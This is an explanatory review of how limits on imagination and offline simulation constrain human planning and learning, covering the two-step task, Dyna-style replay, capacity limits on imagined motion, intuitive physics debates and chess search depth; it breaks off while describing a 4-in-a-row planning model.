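# How imagination and offline simulation limit human planning and learning

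## What are imagination and offline simulation, and how could they limit a planner?

Mental simulation means running an internal model to predict what would follow from an event or action. The model is whatever a person or machine knows about how situations change and what actions lead to. Much of this simulation happens unnoticed, as when the motor system predicts the result of a movement in under a tenth of a second. Imagination is the part that a person experiences and can usually start and stop at will, such as picturing a sofa in a room before buying it. A planner uses both imagination and unnoticed simulation to predict where several courses of action would lead, then picks the one with the best expected result.

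In an early statement of the idea, Craik (1943) argued in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise. An engineer can use such a model to design a bridge without building several and sending a train over each. The model need not look like what it represents. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys and levers, and it worked because their movements combined in the same way as the rhythms of the tide. Craik added that any such model is an analogy, so it must stop matching what it represents at some point.

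For example, a person leaving work may need to buy groceries and collect a parcel from an office that shuts at six. By imagining both orders, they realize that the office will be closed if they shop first, while collecting the parcel first only means heavy traffic on the way to the shop. They already knew all the facts involved, but simulation let them work out the consequences of combining them.

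### Why no planner can simulate everything

The errand has two orderings, but most problems have far more. In the game 4-in-a-row, two players take turns placing tokens on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a line wins. The opening player has 36 squares to choose from, the opponent then has 35, and so on, so the first four moves can be played in 1,413,720 ways. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of the field by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, puts the number of positions in which the game is still going at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶.

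Researchers call this branching set of futures a search tree. If a planner has K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K to the power N sequences. Ten options at each of six steps give one million sequences, and a seventh step raises the total to ten million.

How long would a person need for the million? Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings that show simulation at two speeds. In rapid sequences, 40 to 200 milliseconds separate one simulated step from the next. A slower process takes about 800 milliseconds per step and probably lies closer to what people experience as planning. The six-step tree has 1,111,110 situations in it, counting those along the way. Visiting each of them once would take more than ten days at the slow speed and about twelve hours at the very fastest, supposing that anyone could keep that up. (Whether the fast and slow processes do different jobs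 in planning is still an open question.)

So a planner has to leave most of the tree unvisited. It can stop after a few steps and guess how good the resulting situation is, drop branches that look poor, or skip simulation and do what worked last time.

### Planning against habit: the two-step task

Repeating what worked before is often sensible, and model-free learning is a way of doing this. The learner stores a value for each action, raises it when things turn out better than expected, lowers it when they turn out worse, and chooses by the stored values. Model-based learning means choosing by simulating consequences with an internal model. Stored values are quick to use, but they become outdated when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, a purely model-free commuter has to reach the barrier, perhaps several times, before switching routes. A model-based commuter who hears about the closure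 on the radio can switch that same evening.

The two kinds of learner usually make the same choices, which makes them hard to tell apart by their behavior. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, built a task in which the two learners choose differently, and this "two-step task" has since become the standard tool. On each of 201 trials, a person chose between two options, here called A and B. Option A led to one screen (say blue) 70% of the time and to another (say green) 30% of the time. Option B did the reverse. On the second screen, the person chose again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly through the session, so people had to keep learning.

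The telling trials are the ones where a rare transition ends in a win. Suppose a person currently estimates that the best option on the blue screen pays off 60% of the time and the best one on the green screen 40%. A model-based learner works out the first choice from these figures:

- A is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54
- B is worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

The person picks A, lands on green against the odds, takes the best option there and wins. If the win moves the estimate for that option halfway towards certainty, from 0.4 to 0.7, the sums change:

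- A is now worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63
- B is now worth 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.67

The model-based learner therefore switches to B, the better way to get back to green. The model-free learner has no record of which option leads where, and it becomes more likely to choose A again because a reward followed that choice.

The 17 people whom Daw and colleagues tested used both model-based and model-free learning. As a group, they tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but this tendency depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, a difference that a pure model-free learner would ignore. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed the effect of reward, 10 showed the dependence on transition that indicates planning, and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which the value of an option is *w* times its model-based value plus (1 − *w*) times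 its model-free value. The median person gave 39% of the weight to the model-based values.

Researchers have since disputed what the task measures. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that people with fuller instructions chose mainly by planning, and that a planner with a mistaken idea of the task can look like someone who mixes planning with model-free learning. Others have argued that a sophisticated form of model-free learning can look like planning. The 39% is best read as a description of how people chose in that version of the task, not as a measure of how much they can plan.

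It also does not mean that people lost money by planning too little. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated learners doing the task with every mixture from pure model-free to pure model-based, using 1,000 sets of drifting chances of winning. The planners earned no more than the others. The chances all stayed between 25% and 75%, so a better choice gained little, and they drifted slowly enough for stored values to track them. Rare transitions also led to the wrong screen three times in ten, even when the plan was good. When Kool and colleagues redesigned the task so that planning earned more, their participants planned more.

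### Simulation at the moment of choice, and offline

Daw and colleagues gave people two seconds for each choice, which leaves little time to think. But people can also simulate before a choice comes up. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues distinguish three times when a person can simulate: on first receiving the relevant information, offline (while not acting on the task, as in rest or sleep), or when choosing. Someone who reads at lunch that the parcel office now shuts at five might work out a new order for their errands right away, during a dull hour in the afternoon, or only at the office door. Simulating offline has the advantage of using time that nothing else needed.

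Machine learning supplied a precise version of this. In a family of algorithms called Dyna, the learner builds an internal model from real experience, uses the model to generate made-up experience, and adjusts its stored values as if the made-up events had happened. It can then look up those values when it needs to act. Simulation can therefore train habits rather than compete with them. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, calls this use of simulation background planning, as opposed to decision-time planning. In brains, a candidate for the same role is replay, activity that repeats or recombines the sequences seen during experience.

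Offline simulation and imagination overlap but are not the same. An athlete who mentally rehearses a dive while sitting in an armchair is doing both. Any rehearsal the brain does during sleep is offline simulation, but it isn't deliberate imagination because people can't start and stop it at will.

In research on people and animals, "offline" means only that the learner is not busy with the task. In machine learning, "offline" training usually means learning from a fixed set of data without gathering more. A Dyna learner that simulates between actions is offline in the psychological sense during those pauses, but it is not an offline learner in the machine-learning sense, because it keeps acting and collecting new data.

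### Four ways in which simulation can be the limit

A planner's simulation can be limited in how much it holds at once, how fast it runs, how accurate its internal model is, and which futures it covers. On the errand, one person may forget about the ice cream while working out the traffic. Another may have to set off before finishing the comparison. A third may believe that the office shuts at six when it shuts at five, and a fourth may never think of asking a neighbour to fetch the parcel. All four come home without the parcel or with melted ice cream, and an observer who saw only the result could not tell which limit was responsible. Research on planning faces this difficulty in general. Researchers cannot see the planning process, so they mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices.

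A planner may simulate too slowly or simulate the wrong futures, and fixing one fault may do nothing for the other. With ten options per step, a planner who simulates ten times faster can look only one step further ahead in the same time, and doubling the speed adds less than a third of a step. Choosing well which futures to simulate can do much more. A planner who considers only the two most promising options at each step has 64 six-step sequences to simulate instead of a million, and loses nothing if the best sequence is among the 64. But if the best sequence starts with a move that looks bad, the planner will miss it, and simulating faster won't help as long as the planner considers only the same two options.

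Errors in the internal model limit planning in a different way. If the model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole six-step sequence right is 0.9 to the power 6, or about 53%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 94%. Looking further ahead is worth the effort only if the model's predictions are still accurate enough to be useful at that distance.

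The type of error also matters. As Hamrick notes, many human simulations are slow, noisy and short on detail, and some get the dynamics of the world systematically wrong. A planner can reduce noise by averaging many rollouts (simulated sequences followed forward from the present). If the errors are independent, averaging a hundred rollouts cuts the random error to a tenth. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, because every rollout repeats it, so more simulation would make the planner more confident in the wrong answer.

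### Three meanings of "close to optimal"

Whether human simulation is nearly as good as it could be depends on the standard of comparison. There are at least three, and people can do well by one and badly by another.

The strictest standard is the optimal choice for the problem, which is the one that unlimited computation would find. In the usual formulation, each action has a set of possible outcomes with probabilities and values, and the optimal action is the one with the highest expected value, regardless of how long it takes to find.

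A choice is resource-rational if it is the best that a planner can do once the time and effort of thinking count as costs. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define this over mental procedures and not over actions. Among all the procedures that a given brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

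If people are resource-rational, some of what looks like laziness is a sensible way to save effort. But nobody can directly measure how much effort thinking takes, and a theorist who assumes it takes enough can explain almost any mistake as rational. A claim that people are resource-rational is therefore only as strong as the independent evidence about that effort. Lieder and Griffiths offer the idea as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging it, and they wrote that it was too early to know how resource-rational people are.

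The remaining standard, which concerns learning, is the most skill that any learner could have gained from the same experience. A learner who comes near it has high sample efficiency. Offline simulation matters here because rehearsal lets a learner get more from past events. Lieder and Griffiths use a similar standard when they relax their definition to the best procedure given a person's limited information about the world. But that definition takes the person's information as given, so it doesn't address whether someone else would have learned more from the same events.

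An example from Lieder and Griffiths, with some figures added, shows how a choice can meet one standard and fail another. A person choosing among seven gambles wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. Suppose the sixth would have paid $2 more on average. By the standard of the problem, the choice was a mistake. But stopping was resource-rational if working through one more gamble takes 50 cents' worth of time and effort and the person can expect it to improve the winnings by only 30 cents. If it took only 5 cents' worth, stopping would have failed both standards.

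Suppose the person now plays a hundred rounds in which the sixth gamble is nearly always the best. Someone who hasn't noticed this still expects 30 cents from another look and, given that belief, is right to stop. A better learner would have noticed the pattern in the same rounds and gone straight to the sixth gamble.

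## How much can a person simulate at once, and how accurately?

To cross a busy station hall, a person has to predict where several other people will be in a few seconds. Balaban and Ullman (2025), in *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination*, found that people can imagine the movement of only one object at a time. They ran nine experiments with 313 participants in total, all preregistered, meaning that they committed to their methods before collecting the data. People can usually follow three or four moving objects that they can see, and Ullman told the Harvard Gazette (*Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination*) that he and Balaban had expected a similar limit for imagined objects.

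### The imagined-ball task

Participants watched a short animation of a ball moving under gravity. The animation stopped before the ball landed, and they had to imagine the rest of its motion and signal when it hit the ground. With one ball, their signals closely matched the landing time calculated by a physics program. So imagined balls move at about the speed of real ones, and researchers can use people's timing to study how they imagine the motion of two balls.

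Balaban and Ullman compared a Parallel Model, in which both balls move together, with a Serial Model, in which only one ball moves at a time. Suppose the balls would land 1 second and 1.5 seconds after the animation stops. Someone who simulates them in parallel signals the landings at 1 and 1.5 seconds. Someone who finishes the first ball before starting the second signals at 1 and 2.5 seconds, and someone who alternates between them in small steps signals at 2 and 2.5 seconds. The last signal is one second late in any serial simulation, regardless of how the person switches between the balls.

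With two balls, the Serial Model fitted people's responses better. A further experiment ruled out that people imagine both balls correctly but struggle to give two signals. Others ruled out noise, which would make the signals less precise but not consistently late. Lack of motivation was also ruled out, as offering people money for accuracy made no apparent difference. The serial pattern also appeared when the balls passed out of sight more naturally, and when the physics was extremely simple. But people did much better when both balls stayed visible until they landed.

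Grouping helped a little. Two balls that move in tandem are almost one object, so a person could time one and guess the other. Balaban and Ullman reported in an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* session (2024) that even grouping this strong reduced the serial pattern without removing it.

The better fit of the Serial Model doesn't prove that people strictly alternate between the balls, because imagining both moving together at half speed until the first one landed would produce the same signals. The distinction makes little difference for planning, since simulating two objects takes about twice as long as simulating one either way. Imagining five people walking for two seconds would take ten seconds, which is too slow to keep up with the real people.

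A more important reservation is that the task requires deliberate imagination. A limit on what people can move in their imagination may not apply to simulation they don't notice, such as the motor system's predictions.

### Why people can picture more objects than they can move

Images that stay still are easier to hold. Keogh and Pearson (2017) asked people to imagine between one and seven striped discs, while cues that stayed on the screen showed the color and tilt of each. They then showed a different disc to each eye, as Keogh explains in Undark's *Our Visual Imagination Is Severely Limited*. People see only one of the two, and are more likely to see the red one if they have just imagined a red disc, so the test measures imagery without relying on people's descriptions of it. The effect fell to chance when people had to imagine about three or four discs, and the images became less precise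 as soon as there was more than one.

People's own descriptions are a poor guide to how much they can imagine. *Difficulty Limits of Visual Mental Imagery* compared subjective reports with objective performance and found that the reports could be too optimistic, probably because of an "illusion of detail". Ullman similarly remarked that he can close his eyes and see a tower of blocks fall, and that it doesn't feel limited.

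Atkin, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *The relation between the capacities of imagination and visual memory in the short-term*, used closely matched tasks and found that people could hold fewer imagined items in mind than items they had just seen. Changing the time available made no difference, so the gap doesn't seem to come from people building their images too slowly. With more complex objects, the capacity of imagination matched that of visual short-term memory but remained below that of visual working memory.

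People can usually track three or four objects in plain view, but the number depends on the task. According to *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, it drops to one or two when people must also remember which object is which. A fixed number of mental slots would not explain why people in an experiment by Alvarez and Franconeri, cited in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, tracked eight objects with 94% accuracy when the objects moved slowly enough.

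Some of the difference between these numbers comes from how they were measured. People who track three or four visible objects are succeeding at the task, whereas at three or four imagined discs Keogh and Pearson could no longer detect any effect of imagery. The tasks also differ in how much the brain has to do. An observer can see where a visible ball is and only has to keep attending to it. Someone holding a static image in mind gets less help from the eyes, but once they have built the image, they only have to maintain it. Someone imagining a moving ball has to work out its new position at every moment from its last position and speed, without confusing it with the other ball. The fairest comparison for imagined balls is probably the one or two visible objects that people can track while remembering which is which, so the gap between seeing and imagining may be smaller than "four against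 one" suggests.

Balaban and Ullman have also proposed that the mind uses separate processes to simulate how objects move and to render what they look like. If so, the two capacities need not match. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (2025) disputes this separation, citing the case of people who lack visual imagery.

### Intuitive physics as a few noisy rollouts

A limit of one moving object is hard to reconcile with a leading theory of how people predict physical events. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine" that works much like the software that moves objects in video games. It starts from a rough three-dimensional model of the scene and applies approximate physical rules over one short interval after another. It repeats this simulation a few times with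 the objects in slightly different starting positions, because people don't see exactly where everything is.

In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers, each a haphazard stack of ten blocks, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the tower would fall. Battaglia and colleagues gave the same towers to a computer model. It shifted the blocks at random, typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side, and added a force about as strong as a light tap. It then simulated what happened next and averaged the share of blocks that fell. The model's averages correlated with people's at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the random shifts and taps, the correlation was 0.64.

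People judged 66% of the towers correctly, and the model helps explain some of their mistakes. One delicately balanced tower stayed standing, but people rated it among the most unstable. The noisy model made the same error because almost any small shift of the blocks brings that tower down.

The same model also predicted people's answers to other questions. For 89% of towers, its prediction was within 45 degrees of the direction in which people expected the tower to fall. When some blocks were ten times heavier than others, people took the weights into account in about the same way as the model. In the hardest test, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. Their judgments correlated with the model's at 0.89 when they didn't know the direction of the bump and 0.86 when they did. Simple rules based on features such as the tower's height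 consistently predicted people's answers less well than the model did.

Battaglia and colleagues used the variation in a person's answers to estimate how many rollouts go into one judgment. The fewer rollouts a person averages, the more their answer changes from one attempt to the next. People's answers varied about as much as they would with three to seven rollouts.

Running more simulations than this would add little. Suppose a tower falls in 80% of noisy rollouts, and a person goes with the majority. They will answer "it will fall" 80% of the time with one rollout, 90% with three, and 97% with seven. If the tower is the delicately balanced one, that answer is wrong, and only a better view of the blocks would help.

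It is harder to explain how people could simulate ten blocks at all. If a collapse takes one second and people imagined the blocks moving one at a time at real speed, simulating it five times would take 50 seconds. But people can tell at a glance that a stack of dishes looks unsafe. Either the simulation behind these judgments isn't subject to the one-at-a-time limit that Balaban and Ullman found, or people don't simulate all ten blocks.

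### Evidence that people don't simulate the whole scene

Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021) argue in *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* that the theory commits its supporters to three claims: a simulation must keep every object in existence, move all the objects by the same clock, and give people probabilities that are consistent with one another. They tested each claim in an experiment first described in a conference paper, *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (2019).

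In the first experiment, 100 people saw a tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed blocks, and chose the picture that showed the tower after it fell. The three wrong pictures showed impossible results, such as a missing block or a block that had changed color. People got 6.33 out of 14 right on average, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. Even when three of the ten blocks were missing from each wrong picture, they chose correctly only 69% of the time. When one block had changed shape, they were right 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

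Forgetting can't explain this, because the tower stayed on the screen while people chose. They may simulate all the blocks but have no access to the details afterwards. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues consider this possibility but find it odd that someone could use a simulation to judge whether a tower will fall, yet get no information from it about any particular block.

The second experiment tested the shared clock. Sixty people watched the first two seconds of scenes in which, for example, two balls rolled down separate ramps, and said which would reach the ground first. They got 4.77 out of 12 right, while guessing would have averaged 6. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues designed the scenes to mislead by making the ball that would land second move faster or have fewer obstacles ahead, so the score doesn't show how often people get the order wrong in ordinary life.

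A person who can move only one imagined ball at a time would have to time the first, remember the result, and then time the second. That makes mistakes likely, but it doesn't obviously explain a score below chance. Relying on the misleading cues would explain it, and 35 of the 60 participants said they had used rules of some kind, while 8 described simulating or visualizing.

The third experiment concerned the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Sixty people watched clips of a cannonball flying towards a falling pink sphere, which ended before the two could meet. At separate points, they estimated the chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, and the chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass. The second can't be more likely than the first, yet people rated it 7.29 percentage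 points higher on average. Counting outcomes in a single set of rollouts could not produce this error, because every rollout with both events also has the sphere on the grass. People who said they had used simulation made larger errors.

*A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* tested for the conjunction fallacy in several new physical reasoning tasks and found it in some but not others.

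### The reply: people simulate only part of a scene

In *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, Smith, Hamrick and colleagues give the standard answer that supporters of a mental physics engine offer to evidence of physical mistakes. They point out that many well-known errors come from studies that used abstract diagrams or asked people to explain principles, which may call on a different kind of reasoning. This doesn't explain the errors found by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues very well, because they showed people scenes made with physics engine software and asked what would happen in them.

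In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass and colleagues offer a better answer, suggesting that people simulate only the parts of a scene they think relevant. Someone may leave out the cannonball when asked about the sphere alone and include it when asked about both. Suppose that the sphere ends up on the grass in 40% of a person's simulations without the cannonball. In 50% of the simulations with the cannonball, the two collide and the sphere then ends up on the grass. The person then commits the conjunction fallacy, even though each estimate accurately reflects the simulations it came from. A model based on this idea closely fitted people's answers, both on scenes like the original ones and on new ones.

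The reply defends the simulation account by dropping the claim that people simulate everything in front of them. Partial simulation could also explain the missing blocks, if people judge a tower by simulating the motion of only the few blocks that look precarious. However, Bass and colleagues tested the idea on the conjunction fallacy, not on the tower task.

Some judgments may need no simulation. People can predict whether sand will stay inside a closed can when someone shakes it without working out how the grains collide. In *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics* (2023), Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum use a task about whether a beam will tip over to describe how people might rely on rules of thumb to avoid the effort of simulating. Two of the three had helped build the case for the physics engine ten years earlier, so the two sides are now closer, though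 they still disagree about how often people simulate.

### How people choose what to leave out

If people simulate only part of a scene, they must somehow choose which part. Ho and colleagues (2022) studied this choice using mazes, and *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) describes and reanalyzes their experiment. Participants planned a route from a blue circle to a green square, around a central cross and several L-shaped walls. The walls then disappeared, participants followed their planned route from memory, and Ho and colleagues tested how well they remembered where each wall had been.

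People remembered some walls much better than others. Ho and colleagues explained the pattern by proposing that people plan with a simplified version of the maze, chosen to maximize

value of the plan made with that version − a cost for each object in it.

A wall that would block an otherwise good route is worth including, and a wall in a far corner is not.

It is unclear how a person could find the best simplified maze. With seven walls there are 2⁷ = 128 possible simplified mazes, and to know exactly how good each one is, a person would have to compare it with a plan made using the full maze, which would remove the need to simplify. People might instead learn from experience which objects tend to matter, but that helps less in a new kind of problem.

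Chen and colleagues propose that people don't choose a simplified version in advance but build one while simulating. In their "just-in-time" model, planning a route through the maze goes as follows:

1. Plan a route as if the L-shaped walls weren't there.
2. Follow it in simulation one step at a time, checking each next step against the maze on the screen.
3. If a wall is in the way, add that wall to the representation and plan again from there.
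4. Gradually forget walls that haven't mattered for a while.

In the memory test, the two theories did almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for just-in-time and 0.93 for the theory that people choose the best version. The difference was larger in two experiments by Ho and colleagues, in which the walls were invisible until people moved the mouse over them. The just-in-time model predicted which walls people would uncover with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the other theory.

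Chen and colleagues then designed a test in which the theories make opposite predictions. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. Some obstacles were sure to be hit but had no effect on which bucket the ball fell into, while others had a large effect but would be hit only about half the time. People remembered the first kind better. This fits the just-in-time model, in which people add objects as the simulated ball runs into them. The rival model, in which people represent whatever is useful for the answer, predicts better memory for the second kind. The correlation with people's memory was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for the rival.

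So people remember obstacles that turn out not to affect the answer. Finding out in advance which ones matter would take more simulation. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time model included fewer objects on average than the rival theory. Chen and colleagues also gave each model a score that fell with the length of the route, the amount of computation and the number of objects held in mind. The just-in-time model scored highest under most assumptions about the size of the penalties for computation and memory. But when the penalty for computation was large and the penalty for memory was small, including every wall from the start scored higher.

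### Does simplifying remove the limit?

People can plan in scenes they could never hold in mind whole because simplification reduces the capacity they need, without adding any. Only one thing moves in each of the two tasks that Chen and colleagues used, so a person who can imagine just one moving object could do either task. Good performance on these tasks therefore isn't evidence against the limit that Balaban and Ullman found.

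The maze and obstacles also stay on the screen during planning, so people can look at a wall when they need to instead of remembering it. Someone planning tomorrow's errands in bed has no screen to check. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could search a mental image or their memory in a similar way, but haven't tested this. If people search a mental image, the limits that Keogh and Pearson measured would apply.

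When people leave things out of a simulation, they also risk leaving out the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues note that people can overlook a moving object that matters if nobody points it out. On the partial-simulation account, the conjunction fallacy is an example of this. The person answers quickly, may feel sure of the answer, and can't tell from the simulation that the cannonball was missing.

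The limit is hardest to avoid when two moving things both matter. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues give the example of a bottle rolling towards a slowly closing door. A person can still simulate one object at a time here, by estimating when the bottle will arrive, remembering the answer, and then estimating when the door will shut. This works because neither object affects the other until they meet. But when two people walk towards each other in a corridor and each keeps adjusting to the other's path, someone imagining the scene has to hold both positions in mind and update them in turns, because neither path can be worked out separately. Each extra walker slows every step of the simulation.

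## How many steps ahead do people plan?

Much of the evidence on how far people look ahead comes from chess. In the 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. This let him count the moves they considered and see how far they followed each one. Researchers usually measure this distance in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so someone who considers a capture, the opponent's recapture and then a check has looked three plies ahead.

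De Groot found that chess grandmasters chose better moves than players well below them but did not reliably look further ahead. Even grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred continuations, as Gobet (1998) recounts in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*. Their advantage was that they understood positions faster. De Groot thought that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood more about a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

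Strong players are also much better at rebuilding a position from memory after a brief look, if it could have come from a real game. *Cognitive and neuronal bases of expertise*, Campitelli's doctoral thesis (2003), reports that a grandmaster put 83% of the pieces in the right place and a much weaker player 47%. With randomly placed pieces, they managed 22% and 16%. Chase and Simon had explained such results in 1973 by proposing that experts recognize familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Some chunks also bring good moves to mind. On this account, strong players simulate about as much as others but choose better lines of play to simulate.

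### Why estimates of depth in chess disagree

The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had tested too few players to detect a difference in depth. The players were also too similar in skill. Chassy and Gobet (2011) note in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that de Groot mostly compared grandmasters with players who were themselves about 600 points above average on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. A player with a 200-point lead on this scale has a 76% chance of winning.

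Gobet gave one of de Groot's positions to 48 Swiss players with a wider range of ratings. They had up to 30 minutes to choose a move while thinking aloud.

| Level (Elo rating) | Average depth in plies | Different first moves considered | Positions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 58 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 58 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 3.7 | 6.5 | 57 |
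| Class B (1600–1800) | 2.9 | 4.8 | 34 |

Stronger players looked further ahead on average, but only by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points. The length of each player's longest line did not differ reliably between skill levels. A Class A player followed the longest line, 23 plies, perhaps because he couldn't tell who was winning until he reached a very simple ending. A master can stop after five plies if he can already see that the position is won.

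How far ahead players search also depends on the position. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used very complex positions and found that skill strongly affected how deeply and quickly players searched and how many positions they considered. Among strong masters, some of these measures were ten times higher than in earlier studies. They concluded that previous research had "vastly underestimated experts' search potential". However, the figures for strong masters may come from only two people. Campitelli's thesis, from the year before, describes a similar set of tests with one grandmaster, one international master (the title below grandmaster) and two weaker players, and the article may use the same data.

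In the easier positions, then, researchers were probably measuring how far players needed to look and not how far they could. This would also explain a puzzling result by Saariluoma, which Gobet describes. Masters searched to an average depth of 5.1 moves, while an international master and a grandmaster, who were stronger, searched only 3.6. (Comparing such figures with Gobet's is risky, because a chess "move" can mean either one ply or a turn by each side.)

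Think-aloud studies may miss many of the moves that players simulate. The masters in Gobet's study mentioned about one position every 12 seconds, but the slower of the two kinds of simulation found in brain recordings takes less than a second per step. The masters presumably spent some of the remaining time judging positions.

In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011) repeated de Groot's experiment with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players, and everyone searched much faster than the players in older studies. The researchers still judged that the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

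### Looking further or recognizing more

Few researchers now think that chess skill comes entirely from search or entirely from recognition. In Gobet's study, players' ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality. They still accounted for 18% after he controlled for how much and how deeply each player searched, so strong players must have had some other advantage.

Recognizing a pattern can lead a player to search more deeply or less deeply. The player can think of the next few moves without working them out, which makes it easier to look further ahead. But the player may also be able to tell from the pattern who is winning, and then has no need to look further. Gobet suggests that improving players learn the moves that go with a pattern before they learn to judge the resulting positions. If so, they would search more deeply for some years and less deeply later.

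Memory can also replace planning. Chassy and Gobet analyzed 76,562 chess games and estimated that masters have memorized about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this knowledge as "compiled search", because other players did the searching, often decades earlier. A master who plays ten opening moves from memory may appear to have planned far ahead without having simulated anything.

Several researchers have tried to separate search from recognition by limiting thinking time. Recognition is fast, so players who mainly rely on it should play almost as well with less time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once. He had little time for each move but played only slightly below his tournament standard. But Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure,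 or having to count backwards while playing, affected experts more than novices.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared games between the same top grandmasters at different speeds. They used a chess program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves when they had about three minutes per move, and 6.85 when they had less than 30 seconds. Chabris and Hearst took this as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed.

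Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures in an unpublished reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. The grandmasters made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time, and he argued that the increase would have been larger for players who depended on search.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because thinking time has only a small effect on search depth when the tree grows quickly. With a sixth of the time, someone who relied entirely on search would lose less than one ply if they considered ten options at each ply, and about two and a half plies if they considered only two. A modest rise in blunders is consistent with either account. Counting blunders also misses the small inaccuracies that, according to Gobet, decide more games at this level than blunders do.

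### Does it help to see the board?

Chabris and Hearst tested whether grandmasters play worse when they can't see the pieces. They used fast games from an annual tournament in Monaco, where the same grandmasters played each other once with the pieces in view and once "blindfold", looking at an empty board on a screen. The players made 7.63 blunders per 1,000 moves when blindfold and 6.85 when they could see the pieces, a difference that was not statistically reliable. If planning in chess is hard because players can't keep the position in mind, they should have played much worse blindfold.

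In *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010) repeated the analysis with a stronger chess program and added tournaments from 2002 to 2007. In the newer games, blunders were clearly more common in blindfold play (8.42 per 1,000 moves) than with the pieces in view (5.84). In the original games, the number of blunders per move differed reliably between the two conditions, but the number per game did not.

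Not seeing the board hurts players' performance, though only a little in absolute terms. In the newer tournaments, it led to one extra blunder per player about every nine games. The true effect could be larger if players chose safer moves when blindfold, as Gobet suggests they may have.

The comparison shows that top grandmasters can hold the present position in mind almost as well as they can see it. It doesn't show that imagining future positions is easy, because players have to do that whether or not they can see the board. The result also may not apply to beginners, who would have to remember each piece, whereas grandmasters can remember a position as a few familiar patterns. Chess also avoids the worst limit on human imagination, the difficulty of moving two objects at once, because nearly every move shifts a single piece.

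### Inferring depth from people's moves

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build a model that predicts individual players' moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, chose the simpler game of 4-in-a-row, which is still complex enough to reward planning many steps ahead. Their model chooses a move as follows:

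1. Score the position by counting useful patterns, such as three tokens in a line with room for a fourth. Each pattern has a weight, and the score is the weighted total with some random noise added.
2. Overlook some patterns at random, as a person does when their attention lapses. The model does this before it starts searching.
3. List the possible moves, score the positions they lead to, and discard the moves that look poor.
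4. Take the most promising line found so far and extend it by one ply, assuming that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the player.
5. Update the scores and go back to step 3. After a number of rounds that varies at random, stop and play the move with the highest score.

This procedure, called best-first search, can switch between candidate moves as it searches. In an example from the paper, one move for black scores 2.3 and another 1.8, so the model looks at white's replies to the first. Those replies lead to scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2. White would choose the reply that leads to 0.3, so the model lowers the first move's score to 0.3 and turns to the move that scores 1.8.

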